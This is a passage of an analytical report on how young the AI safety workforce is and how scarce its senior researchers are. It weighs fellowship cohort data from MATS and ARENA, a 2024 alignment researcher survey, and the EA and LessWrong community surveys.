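# The Youth of the AI Safety Workforce and the Scarcity of Senior Researchers

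## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and what "young" and "senior" mean

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical branch includes alignment (getting systems to act as people intend), interpretability (working out how a model turns inputs into outputs) and evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities). Its governance branch deals with policy, law and institutions. People in the field often describe the workforce as young and short of senior researchers, meaning people who can set a research direction and supervise others. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, already thought that safety work linked to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's money and career, lacked people able to guide and train juniors. Whether the description is accurate depends on who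 counts as part of the workforce and what "young" and "senior" measure.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus in practice on what makes a topic AI safety. They argue for a wide definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation. They observe that researchers and organizations in the field often use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The choice of definition affects any headcount, because the wide one adds a whole academic community with its own conferences and professors.

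People also change what they call themselves. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) quotes a researcher who does alignment but "not that crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, the same person might have said the opposite. That researcher could easily skip a questionnaire addressed to "AI safety researchers".

### Where people work

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) maps about 115 organizations, including funders, policy institutes, training programmes, companies and government bodies. Most researchers work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities or government institutes, or are in fellowships that last a few months.

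AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety teams. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025), companies and nonprofits now do much of the work that universities might once have done, partly because frontier models cost so much to train and their developers keep them closed. The company safety teams are small compared with the rest of the staff. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

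Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models, depend largely on donors, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. Some people at universities work in dedicated centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Others are professors and doctoral students in ordinary computer science departments who write about safety among other topics.

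Governments entered the field late. The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023, describes itself as the first state-backed organization dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries and credit the British one with attracting technical talent to government despite paying less than companies do.

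A fellowship is a selective, temporary programme in which participants do research under a mentor, an established researcher who often has a job elsewhere. The best documented is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs in Berkeley and London. Its fellows are trainees, but they publish. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers every paper accepted since 2019 by the three big machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It credits MATS with leading 48 safety papers, more than any other organization, and Google DeepMind with leading 42. This count favours fellowships, which got credit even if only the acknowledgments mentioned them, while a company got credit only if its own staff led the paper. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers when any affiliation counts. Even so, it would be odd to leave fellows out of the workforce, and including them adds a large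 group of beginners.

### From a few groups to the expansion after 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 (it closed in 2024), and for about a decade the field had few other organizations. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues set up CHAI in 2016. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 literature review, shows yearly publications rising from 2016 onward. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

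As late as 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI meetings. Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS all began that year. The Center for AI Safety followed in 2022, and METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes in 2023. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024; in 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. A language model sorted these papers by title and abstract, so the exact counts depend on how it classified them, but no plausible error would account for the steep increase.

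Anyone with fifteen years in AI safety therefore started when it had a handful of employers.

### Four things that "young" and "senior" can mean

"Young" and "senior" can refer to four things: age, career stage, field tenure and leadership experience. Career stage is how far someone has got in education and work, whatever their age, such as undergraduate, doctoral student, mid-career engineer or professor. Field tenure is the number of years a person has worked on AI safety. Leadership experience means having set a research direction, supervised people or run an organization. In an old profession the four mostly rise together, since nearly everyone enters in their twenties and moves up from there, so using the words loosely causes little confusion. In AI safety, a person can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

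Suppose a 27-year-old joined a safety nonprofit straight from university and has worked there for four years. She has no doctorate and has supervised one intern. A 45-year-old professor of machine learning published his first safety paper last year, after two decades of other research and supervising a dozen doctoral students. He is 18 years older and far ahead in career stage, but she has worked in the field four times as long. Only he has led a laboratory, and neither has led a safety project, though she may well have the better sense of which safety problems are worth a year's work. If these two were the entire field, its average tenure would be two and a half years, which would not indicate that its average age was 36.

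Leech and a commenter on the 2020 essay disagreed about whether seniority in academia counts for much in AI safety research. Leech thought one of academia's big advantages was its "much better distribution of senior researchers". The commenter replied that senior academics would not necessarily have anything useful to say about how to do safety research, and that most people doing it in universities had advisors without good ideas about long-term alignment. Both were giving impressions. If skill at supervising research carries over from neighbouring disciplines, the field can recruit senior people from them. Otherwise it has to train its own, and time spent in the field becomes the measure to watch.

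### Where each count stops

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety workers, and the field has no agreed job definition to start from. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has come closer to a census of the much larger workforce that builds AI. In a 2026 study, it wrote a definition of an AI development job, used a machine learning classifier to find such jobs in US postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and then estimated the size of the workforce from employee profiles.

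Lists of AI safety researchers differ widely in whom they include. Leech gathered several in 2020. Some 94 people had posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018, and to Leech's knowledge 37 of them worked on alignment full time. A roundup of 2019 research covered about 110 researchers. An online group connected with the careers organization 80,000 Hours had 400 members, "almost entirely junior people". The AI Watch database held 778 names, many of them inactive or working on other risks. Someone who sampled the online group would have found a very junior field, but might not have if they had started from the published researchers.

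Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the total at about 400 full-time equivalents, a unit equal to one person working full time. The method, set out in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, shows how soft that number is. Hilton made three estimates of the technical workforce:

- 196, from organizations in AI Watch
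- 580, from an adaptation of Leech's approach, which gives academics a share
- 267, from a list of organizations by Stephen McAleese

The 90% interval around the middle figure alone ran from 125 to 1,848. Hilton also left out people who were still building their skills, which makes the workforce look more experienced than the people trying to join it. The exclusion of work that bears only indirectly on existential risk probably removes many professors.

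It can be hard to count the safety researchers at even one institute. The notes on McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) suggest five as a good conservative estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which had 21 research fellows and senior research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. A reader commented that, of the five people on the centre's relevant page, one was already counted in another institute's total and another did not seem to work on safety.

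Counting authors puts academics back in the total. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model. They found 9,634 authors whose papers were about safety and not ethics, of whom only 1,233 had two or more such papers. The other 87% must include both doctoral students starting careers in safety and people who wrote one paper and returned to other work, but the count doesn't separate the two groups.

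Most of these authors probably work outside the organizations that headcounts cover. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text had a connection to a safety organization, programme or funder on a curated list. The gap is smaller than this suggests, though still wide, because the search missed perhaps a tenth of such connections and covered only main-conference papers, while much safety work comes out as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts.

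A looser definition widens the field further. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* tables, Carnegie Mellon University ranks first with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, and Tsinghua University second with 588. The engineering company Robert Bosch has 93. American authors contributed to 11,829 articles, listed as 21% of the world total, which implies a total above 50,000. These counts are higher than the conference counts partly because the observatory includes every kind of English-language article and partly because it defines safety more broadly.

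Researchers who start from a list of organizations largely decide in advance who counts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its literature partly from 35 laboratories and a set of named individuals. Under this approach, someone at Redwood Research is included because of their employer, while someone doing similar work in an unlisted department has to be found another way.

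Including the academics would add senior people, but it might hardly change the field's typical age, because each professor tends to come with several doctoral students. Fellowship records overrepresent beginners because they include everyone who took part, even people who leave for other work when the programme ends. Those who stay may be counted again in an employer's headcount.

### Which evidence bears on which measure

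Age is the hardest of the four to determine because it requires a birth date or a questionnaire. Job titles and publication records are better evidence of career stage and tenure than of age.

| Kind of evidence | Age | Career stage | Field tenure | Experience of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of training cohorts | Yes, if the programme asks | Yes | Little, since most participants are new | Little |
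| Surveys | Yes, for those who answer | Usually | Only if the survey asks | Only if the survey asks |
| Headcounts over several years | No | No | Indirectly, through the rate of growth | No |
| Publication counts | No | No | Roughly, from the date of a first safety paper | No |
| Biographies of people in charge | Sometimes, or a guess from degree dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring interviews and job advertisements | No | What employers want | What employers want | What employers want and struggle to find |
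| Accounts by experienced entrants | For a few people | For a few people | For a few people | For a few people |

Headcounts and job advertisements are the easiest evidence to read too much into. Fast growth means that many people have short tenure, whatever their age. An advertisement for a senior researcher shows that an employer wants one, but not how many exist or how old they are.

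## Ages and career stages in training programmes

Training programmes probably have more information than anyone else about the people entering AI safety, because every applicant has to describe their education and work. They publish only a little of it. Most of the public information concerns MATS, and it covers degrees far better than ages.

### How a fellowship selects people

MATS chooses its mentors first and then looks for fellows to suit them. It said after its Winter 2023–24 programme that it does this because mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, and because their time is so scarce that it is better to reject a strong applicant than to admit a weak one. That winter, 429 people applied and about 15% got in, but individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. In summer 2023, when MATS had 461 applicants, one mentor found nobody good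 enough. The make-up of a cohort therefore depends partly on which mentors take part and what each wants.

The application process now has more steps. Applicants for summer 2026 first filled out a general form, which took an hour or two. According to MATS (2026), those who advanced then went through a mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews that varied by mentor. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem and present what they find.

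MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for that round. Language-model screening removed about a tenth of them, and language-model scoring then left 804 for the mentors to review. The mentors ranked 189, and MATS made 126 offers, or one for every 17 or 18 applicants.

MATS's scoring formula does not consider age, but it can reduce the credit an older applicant gets for a long career in another field. For empirical research, which drew most of the applicants, research skills made up half the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research skills score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the work of the mentors they had chosen. An applicant from a distant field with full marks in all three categories would therefore get 80% of the maximum. A chemist with twenty years of papers could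 score lower than a doctoral student who had published on interpretability.

In each round, MATS collects applicants' education, work history, references and test scores, and it later adds mentors' ratings of those it admits. It has published analyses of much of this data, but none by age. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants only by gender and race. The best public figures on age come from an interview.

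### The ages of MATS fellows

Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, described the ages and education of its fellows in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The median fellow is 27. The youngest are 18, since MATS can't take minors, and the oldest in the latest cohort was about 55 or 60. Kidd described the age distribution as roughly log-normal, with most fellows at the young end and a few much older. About 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already have a PhD.

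Kidd gave these round numbers in conversation and didn't make clear whether the median and the degree figures covered one cohort or all 446 people who had been through the programme. But he runs MATS, and the typical fellow would still be a young adult even if the median were off by several years.

A 27-year-old who finished a first degree at 22 has had five years since, enough for a master's degree and a first job, or for most of a doctorate, but rarely for running a research group. The remaining 65% or so of fellows must have a bachelor's or master's degree and no PhD, which fits that age. The long tail puts the average age somewhat above 27. The share of fellows over 40 is more useful for anyone interested in senior recruits, but without quartiles it is impossible to tell whether it is 5% or 15%.

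### Degrees held by fellows

For earlier cohorts there are no ages, only education.

| Group | At most a bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | Are students counted at the level they are studying for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 cohort (60 people) | 37% | 40% | 23% | Yes |
| Winter 2023–24 cohort (63 people) | 41% | 30% | 28% | Yes |
| Alumni who answered a survey in 2024 (72 people) | 40% | 40% | 20% | No |

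In the Winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% were at doctoral level but only 10% had a PhD, so roughly 18% were still working on one. Reading the 28% as finished doctorates would make the cohort seem much more senior than it was. Altogether, 48% were studying for a degree of some kind, compared with about a third of the summer 2023 cohort.

The alumni survey, in which 20% of respondents had PhDs, is a poor guide to how many participants had one when they arrived. MATS reached 46% of the people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Some of them had had two years to finish a degree, and people whose careers had gone well may have been more likely to respond. MATS has warned of this response bias in a later alumni survey.

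The figures for finished PhDs are no evidence of a trend in either direction. They are 20% among early alumni, 10% in Winter 2023–24 and 15% according to Kidd, but MATS counted these groups in different ways and the differences are small. Of the 63 people in the Winter cohort, 10% is about six and 15% would be about nine.

### The applicant pool, and a drop that is probably an error

Larger numbers are available for applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers five rounds, and the table below adds a column totalling the shares.

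| Round | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

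If the figures are right, the doctoral share fell from 28% to 8% in half a year. The commentary beside the table describes this as part of a slow move towards applicants with fewer credentials, and adds that the bachelor's share has grown. But in the table the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35% and then stays there, while the doctoral share rises in every round before the last.

The analysis is almost certainly an internal MATS planning document. It draws on individual applications and mentors' private ratings, which hardly anyone outside MATS could have, and it recommends changes to the selection process for autumn 2026. It names no author, and its front page (MATS, 2026) is dated 10 May 2026. Some of the working notes read as if an AI coding assistant had written them, including a remark that it had saved a fault to "project memory". That might explain why a commentary contradicts the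 numbers next to it.

The best clue to the drop is that about 550 applicants, a quarter of the total, are missing from the table for 10.0. The analysis leaves out people with no recorded education level, and earlier rounds had very few of them. Between 9.0 and 10.0, the doctoral share fell by 20 points, the master's share by four and the no-college share by two, which together almost equal the missing share. MATS had also shortened its application form that year. The most likely explanation is that the new form recorded education differently and the software failed to sort many of the doctoral answers into the old categories. The front page reports a similar software fault, which would have left some columns empty without warning if nobody had caught it.

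This does not prove that the doctoral applicants were there all along. The doctoral group's share would be 33% if every unclassified applicant belonged in it and 8% if none did. The share could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same, so the series is usable only up to 9.0. Up to that point, applicants were becoming more educated. The table's percentages imply that the number at doctoral level grew from roughly 240 to 360, while the whole pool grew by less than a tenth.

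### Who applies and whom mentors choose

The median age may be 27 because most applicants are young, or because mentors prefer younger applicants from a more varied pool. Comparing the ages of applicants and fellows would show which, but MATS has not published applicants' ages. Education is a poor substitute for age, though it allows a rough comparison.

Figures on applicants' education begin with the round after Winter 2023–24, so the winter fellows can best be compared with applicants for the following summer. Of the fellows, 28% were at doctoral level, against 20% of the applicants. About 41% of the fellows had or were studying for a bachelor's at most, against 46% of the applicants. This comparison assumes that the applicant table also counts students at the level they are studying for. It probably does, because only 2% of applicants are listed under "no college", while a fifth of fellows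 have no bachelor's degree.

In a cohort of 63, the doctoral gap amounts to about five people, which could be chance. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if mentors passed over educated applicants in favour of beginners. MATS's remarks also suggest that too few experienced people apply. After the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 programmes, it wrote that it wanted to do more outreach to experienced researchers and engineers. Its current applicant guide, How to get into MATS, lists senior researchers, technical leads and senior policymakers among the people it has accepted.

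The terms of a fellowship probably keep many older people from applying. Fellows give up three months, often in another country, and MATS doesn't employ them. In Winter 2023–24 the stipend was $4,800 a month, after a cut from $40 to $30 an hour. MATS had asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have taken part without a stipend. Some had savings or a job to go back to. MATS acknowledged that the survey couldn't reach people who hadn't applied because the stipend was too low, a group that probably includes engineers in their forties with mortgages and children.

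TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* argues that full-time programmes overseas shut out people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family for months. TARA designed a part-time course for them, which met on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 weeks in 2025. It took 21 of 46 applicants, including full-time software engineers, students and academics in machine learning, and 19 finished. The organizers gave no ages, so it isn't possible to tell whether the part-time format attracted an older group.

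Selection could still lower a cohort's age indirectly. In Winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of the applicants who sat it or had scores on record. MATS's 2026 analysis found that, across three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a better programming score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This is partly to be expected, because scores vary little in a group made up largely of high scorers. If timed coding puzzles favour recent graduates, which is plausible but has not been shown with these data, the test would have made cohorts younger for little gain. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight in the autumn 2026 round.

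Education predicts performance no better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined education with test scores and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' marks. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three. The ratings therefore give little support for preferring people with either more degrees or fewer.

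MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors in the summer 2026 round also ranked returning applicants more often than new ones (15.2% versus 6.2%). Returning applicants were about a quarter of the pool but 86 of the 188 ranked people whose application history MATS knew. They are at least some months older than when they first applied, so this raises the age of a cohort slightly. References from people at AI safety organizations also help applicants, and an accomplished outsider is less likely to have one than a junior person with friends in the field.

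This evidence suggests that MATS fellows are young mainly because the applicants are young. The conclusion is tentative because the table groups people by degree, which puts a 26-year-old doctoral student and a 50-year-old professor in the same row. Mentors could always be choosing the student over the professor without changing the percentages.

### Other programmes

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, comes closest to publishing ages regularly. Unlike research fellows, its participants mostly work through a set curriculum, with a week for projects at the end. ARENA selects them through an application, a coding test and interviews.

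ARENA's September 2025 course had 27 participants, the youngest an 18-year-old student and the oldest a 53-year-old who had worked in software, consulting and academia. Four were undergraduates, up from one in the previous course, and the organizers had noticed a growing number of young applicants with impressive technical skills. The next course, in January 2026, had a narrower age range. ARENA described the vast majority of its 29 participants as in their mid-twenties to early thirties, and only one was an undergraduate. ARENA also described many of them as mid-career software engineers, but only seven of the 29 had at least a year of professional software engineering experience, so "mid-career" can't have its usual meaning here.

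Participants in ARENA's May and June 2026 course were roughly the same ages as those in January, but 12 of the 26 had a PhD or were working on one, compared with seven of 29 in January. ARENA called this its most academically senior cohort so far. Professional experience fell, however, and only four participants had worked as software engineers for more than a year. An earlier cohort of 33, on ARENA's fourth course, had included ten people with over four years of software engineering at top companies and four with at least a PhD-level qualification. Whether the field's recruits are becoming more senior therefore depends on whether seniority is measured by doctoral study or work experience.

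These cohorts are too small to conclude much from any single change. They agree with Kidd's median, and they are a useful check on it because ARENA runs its own selection. The courses also had many more applicants than places, with 571 applicants for 30 offers in the latest round, so ARENA could presumably have chosen an older or younger group.

In 2023 ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, presented its summer programme as one for junior researchers interested in existential risk. ERA's *About the Fellowship* now invites researchers at any career stage, and the only formal condition is that they be at least 18. This change does not show that ERA's fellows have become older, since a programme can be open to senior people and still receive few applications from them.

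Anthropic's fellows programme, Astra, SPAR, LASR Labs, Pivotal and GovAI do not appear to publish their participants' ages. The only available age data are therefore a median for one programme and a verbal description for another. Both programmes recruit mainly for technical work, and ARENA advertises through narrow channels such as the 80,000 Hours job board. Very little is public about the ages of people who train for AI governance, which might suit former civil servants or lawyers better than technical work does.

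### Age at entry and age in the field

All of these are ages at entry, so alumni are now older. A fellow who was 27 when MATS began in late 2021 is now about 32. Kidd reported that 80% of the programme's alumni had gone into permanent work in AI safety, some as independent researchers on grants, so many of those early fellows should still be in the field. Even the most recent fellows are often nearer 28 than 27 when they start a job, because about three-quarters stay on for another six to twelve months of research.

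If a programme admitted the same number of 27-year-olds every year for five years and all of them stayed in the field, their average age at the last intake would be 29. If each intake were larger than the one before, the average would be closer to 27.

The records also include some people who are not new to the field. Eight of the 26 participants in ARENA's latest course already worked in AI safety or had come from another fellowship, and the same person can appear in two or three programmes' figures.

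A bigger gap in the training records is that they leave out people who never joined a programme. Fellowships offer a mentor, a first paper and a reference, and someone who already has these can apply directly for a job. A professor who turns to safety at 50 is more likely to join MATS as a mentor than as a fellow. The median age of people working in the field is therefore almost certainly above 27, but training records can't show by how much.

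## Ages in surveys of the field and of comparable groups

Surveys can reach people who never joined a fellowship, such as a professor who turns to safety at 50, as long as they see the survey and answer it. Few surveys of AI safety researchers have published anything about age. The most useful one is nearly three years old and covers about 125 people who worked on alignment in early 2024. Much larger surveys cover the communities that many safety workers come from, but most people in those communities don't work on AI safety.

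### A survey of alignment researchers in 2024

AE Studio, a for-profit company interested in neglected approaches to alignment, recruited respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion about alignment. The post, *survey for alignment researchers*, described the survey as short and anonymous. Only people with current funding for alignment research were eligible. For each eligible response, the company gave $40 to an AI safety organization that the respondent chose.

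Respondents directed $3,720 to six organizations, which works out at 93 donations. Since 124 people took part, about a quarter of the responses led to no donation. Some of these may have arrived after 9 March, when the company stopped paying, and others probably came from people without funding.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported that a majority of respondents were under 30. They gave neither the exact share nor a median age, but they put the anonymized answers online with the *alignment survey dashboard*. About 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and the team later added that about 75% had been involved for over a year. The median respondent therefore had between one and two years of experience.

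Despite their short time in the field, 18% of respondents (about 22 people) told Berg and colleagues that they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organization. Many of these organizations were probably small. Respondents named about two dozen employers and programmes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also AI Standards Lab, aintelope and Formalizing Boundaries. A 26-year-old with a grant and two collaborators could truthfully have given the same answer as the head of a large laboratory, so the 18% figure is weak evidence that these respondents had supervised people for years.

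The age result is roughly consistent with the training records. The median MATS fellow is 27, and someone who started at 27 and had worked on alignment for one or two years would be 28 or 29. The comparison is inexact because medians don't strictly add up like this, and MATS is only one way into the field.

The survey was for technical researchers, so it doesn't cover the ages of people in AI governance. It probably also missed people in university departments who work on robustness or fairness and wouldn't describe themselves as alignment researchers. Google DeepMind is not on the list of employers, but someone from there may still have taken part, since respondents could choose not to name their employer.

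### The dispute over who answered

One reader of the results had started the survey but given up, finding it longer than the invitation had suggested and its compulsory questions uninteresting. The reader also thought many people would hesitate to answer candidly for a little-known company. The reader guessed that those who finished valued their time less and were less involved in the field. They would tend to be junior, often without full-time work in alignment, and any organizations they led would tend to be young and poorly funded. The reader described all this as speculation from a vague memory.

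The survey team replied with the list of employers and said that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It also defended the incentive, arguing that a $40 donation for a survey that took about 15 minutes came to $160 an hour, roughly the rate of someone earning $330,000 a year.

The reply is good evidence that the respondents weren't hobbyists, but much weaker evidence that they weren't junior. A 24-year-old with a grant and 13 months of experience would count towards both figures. The donation may also have been a weaker incentive than the hourly rate suggests, because the money went to charity and a well-paid researcher at an AI company could donate $40 without taking a personality test.

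The offer probably appealed most to people who cared about one of the recipients. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research in teams, received 37 of the 93 donations. One respondent had heard about the survey in the camp's Slack workspace while the camp's funding was in doubt, and had filled it in largely for the $40 donation. This person was unsure whether they had engaged deeply enough to count as an alignment researcher. The team replied that only seven of the 124 respondents had reported being involved with the camp, and that its public appeal for money might explain its popularity. Seven people are too few to have made the whole sample young, but others could have heard about the survey in the same way without mentioning the camp.

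This respondent also used the team's analysis tool to compare people who had published a paper with those who had not. About 55% of the published group and 75% of the unpublished group supported pausing AI development, so more and less established respondents differed on at least one subject. The tool could also compare the two groups' ages, which would test the objection better, but neither side reported doing this.

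The people the survey missed could change whether a majority of the field was under 30. Hilton's three estimates of the technical workforce in 2023 ranged from 196 to 580. Suppose the true number was 375 and included all 125 respondents, so that the survey reached a third of the field. If 55% of respondents were under 30, but only 40% of everyone else, then only 45% of the field was under 30. These percentages are invented but plausible. Even a random sample of 124 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points for a share near one half.

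The survey is good evidence that alignment had a great many researchers in their twenties in 2024, but much weaker evidence that they were a majority of the field.

Later surveys don't settle the matter. A survey in February 2026 covered people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. They would have been excellent people to ask about age and experience, but the questions concerned the risk of extinction, the arrival of advanced AI and the best use of resources. Some other data are private, but the organizers of the Alignment Jams, a series of short research events, offered to share demographic and other survey results with anyone interested, in a comment on *analysis of ai safety surveys for field building insights*.

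The ages in the 2024 survey are now out of date. A respondent who was 28 then is now 30 or 31, but the steep rise in safety papers since then suggests that many newcomers have joined. Without a new survey, there is no way to tell whether ageing or new arrivals have had the larger effect.

### The rising age of effective altruists

The EA Survey asks people involved in effective altruism about their backgrounds and views. It has age data going back a decade, which no survey of safety researchers has. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents.

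| Year | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27.4 | 25 |
| 2015 | 28.4 | 26 |
| 2017 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2018 | 31.0 | 28 |
| 2019 | 30.7 | 28 |
| 2020 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2022 | 30.6 | 29 |
| 2024 | 32.4 | 31 |

The mean age of respondents rose by five years between 2014 and 2024. It would have risen by ten if the same people had answered in both years. The mean fell by more than a year between 2018 and 2020 before recovering.

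A group can grow older because people stay longer or because newcomers are older when they join. The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of each effect. Respondents first became involved at an average age of 26.7 (the median was 24), so they had been involved for an average of 5.7 years. Those who joined in the earliest years were about 25 on average when they did. If the people who answered in 2014 also joined at that average age, they had been involved for an average of only about 2.4 years. On these assumptions, longer involvement accounts for a little over three years of the five-year rise in average age, and older entry for a little under two.

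The figure of 25 is the weak point in this calculation because it describes only the early joiners who were still answering the survey in 2024. People who joined in middle age may have left more often than people who joined as students. If so, the original newcomers were older than 25 on average, and even more of the increase came from people staying longer.

The average age at which people join effective altruism has risen steadily with each year's joiners, from about 25 to about 28. Recent joiners are on average several years older than undergraduates, although the movement has a reputation for recruiting in universities. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of all respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

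Some of this could come from a change in who answers the survey. In 2022, 3,245 people answered the question about gender, compared with 1,916 in 2024, a fall of 41%. If students and other loosely attached people stopped responding, the survey's average age would rise even if the movement had stayed the same. The survey's researchers believe that less engaged people are less likely to take part, and they point out that nobody knows the movement's true make-up. The upward trend over ten years is probably real, because it began well before responses fell. The size of the latest increase, two years in the median age between 2022 and 2024, is less certain.

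### Why effective altruists are a poor stand-in

The median age of 31 for effective altruists shouldn't be read as a median for AI safety, because most of them don't work on safety and many don't work on any of the movement's causes. Only 28.7% of respondents in 2024 said their main approach to doing good was working full time on an important problem, while 26.5% mainly gave money and 26% were building skills for later. Global poverty and animal welfare have large followings alongside AI, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which summarizes how about 1,850 respondents to the same survey thought the movement should divide its attention between causes.

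Older respondents to the EA Survey have tended to give more support than younger ones to work on problems such as global poverty, and less to work on existential risks. The effective altruists who care most about AI are therefore probably younger than effective altruists overall.

The EA median probably overstates the age of alignment researchers, and AE Studio's surveys support this. Alongside its alignment survey, the company surveyed about 250 effective altruists who were not in technical alignment and who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Most of them were over 30, whereas most of the alignment researchers were under 30. About 65% had at least two years of involvement, compared with 40% of the alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited both groups through forum posts at about the same time and asked them largely the same questions, so this comparison is fairer than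 one between unrelated surveys.

Many safety researchers, especially professors and company employees, have never been involved in effective altruism, so the EA Survey can't show whether they are older or younger than those who have.

The series is more useful as a guide to ageing. It shows that a movement's median age can rise from 25 to 31 within a decade, partly because its early members stay. Most MATS alumni likewise remain in AI safety. But the field's fast-growing intake of people in their twenties holds the average age down, so it will probably age more slowly than effective altruism has, at least until its growth slows.

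### Readers of LessWrong

The LessWrong census is closer to alignment in subject matter, since the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also founded one of the field's first organizations. In the 2024 census, the latest with published ages, the 274 people who gave their age had a mean age of 32 and a median of 31, and the middle half were between 25 and 37.

According to *2022 survey results*, about 60% of the forum's readers who responded in 2011 were in their twenties, and the community had become a bit older by 2022. The median age was 28 in 2022, 29 in 2023 and 31 in 2024.

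Aging alone can't explain a three-year rise in two years, so the group that answered must have changed. The fall in responses from 558 in 2023 to 279 in 2024, when the organizer publicized the survey less because of a busy December, is probably part of the explanation. Regulars seem to have kept answering while newer readers did not. The share of respondents who said they had taken an earlier census rose from 24.7% in *2022 Survey Results* to 30.7% in 2023 and 51.7% in 2024. A small survey that half its respondents have taken before is poorly suited to detecting new arrivals, who are the most likely to be young.

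Few of these readers are safety researchers. In 2024, 41 people, or 15.4% of those who named a field, worked in or studied AI of any kind. More than twice as many had practical computing jobs such as programming. The organizer reported skipping most of the forum's posts about AI.

The census is more useful as a check on AE Studio's survey, because the company found its alignment researchers through the same forum. The median age in the 2023 census was 29, so at least half of the forum readers who answered were under 30. AE Studio could therefore have found a majority under 30 even if alignment researchers were the same ages as other LessWrong readers. Inviting researchers through the mailing lists of machine learning conferences would have been a better test, though it might have produced either an older group or one just as young.

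Readers of the neighbouring blog Astral Codex Ten are older than LessWrong's. The blog's 2025 survey, reported in *ACX Survey Results 2025*, had 5,975 respondents. *the general social survey and the acx survey* gives their mean age as 37.6 and their median as about 40 (the public data put ages into ten-year groups). The two audiences overlap, and nearly half of those who answered the 2022 LessWrong census had also taken the blog's survey that year. The ages found therefore depend on which part of the community is surveyed, and on whether the invitation is emailed to every subscriber, as the blog's is, or posted on a forum.

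### What the field is young compared with

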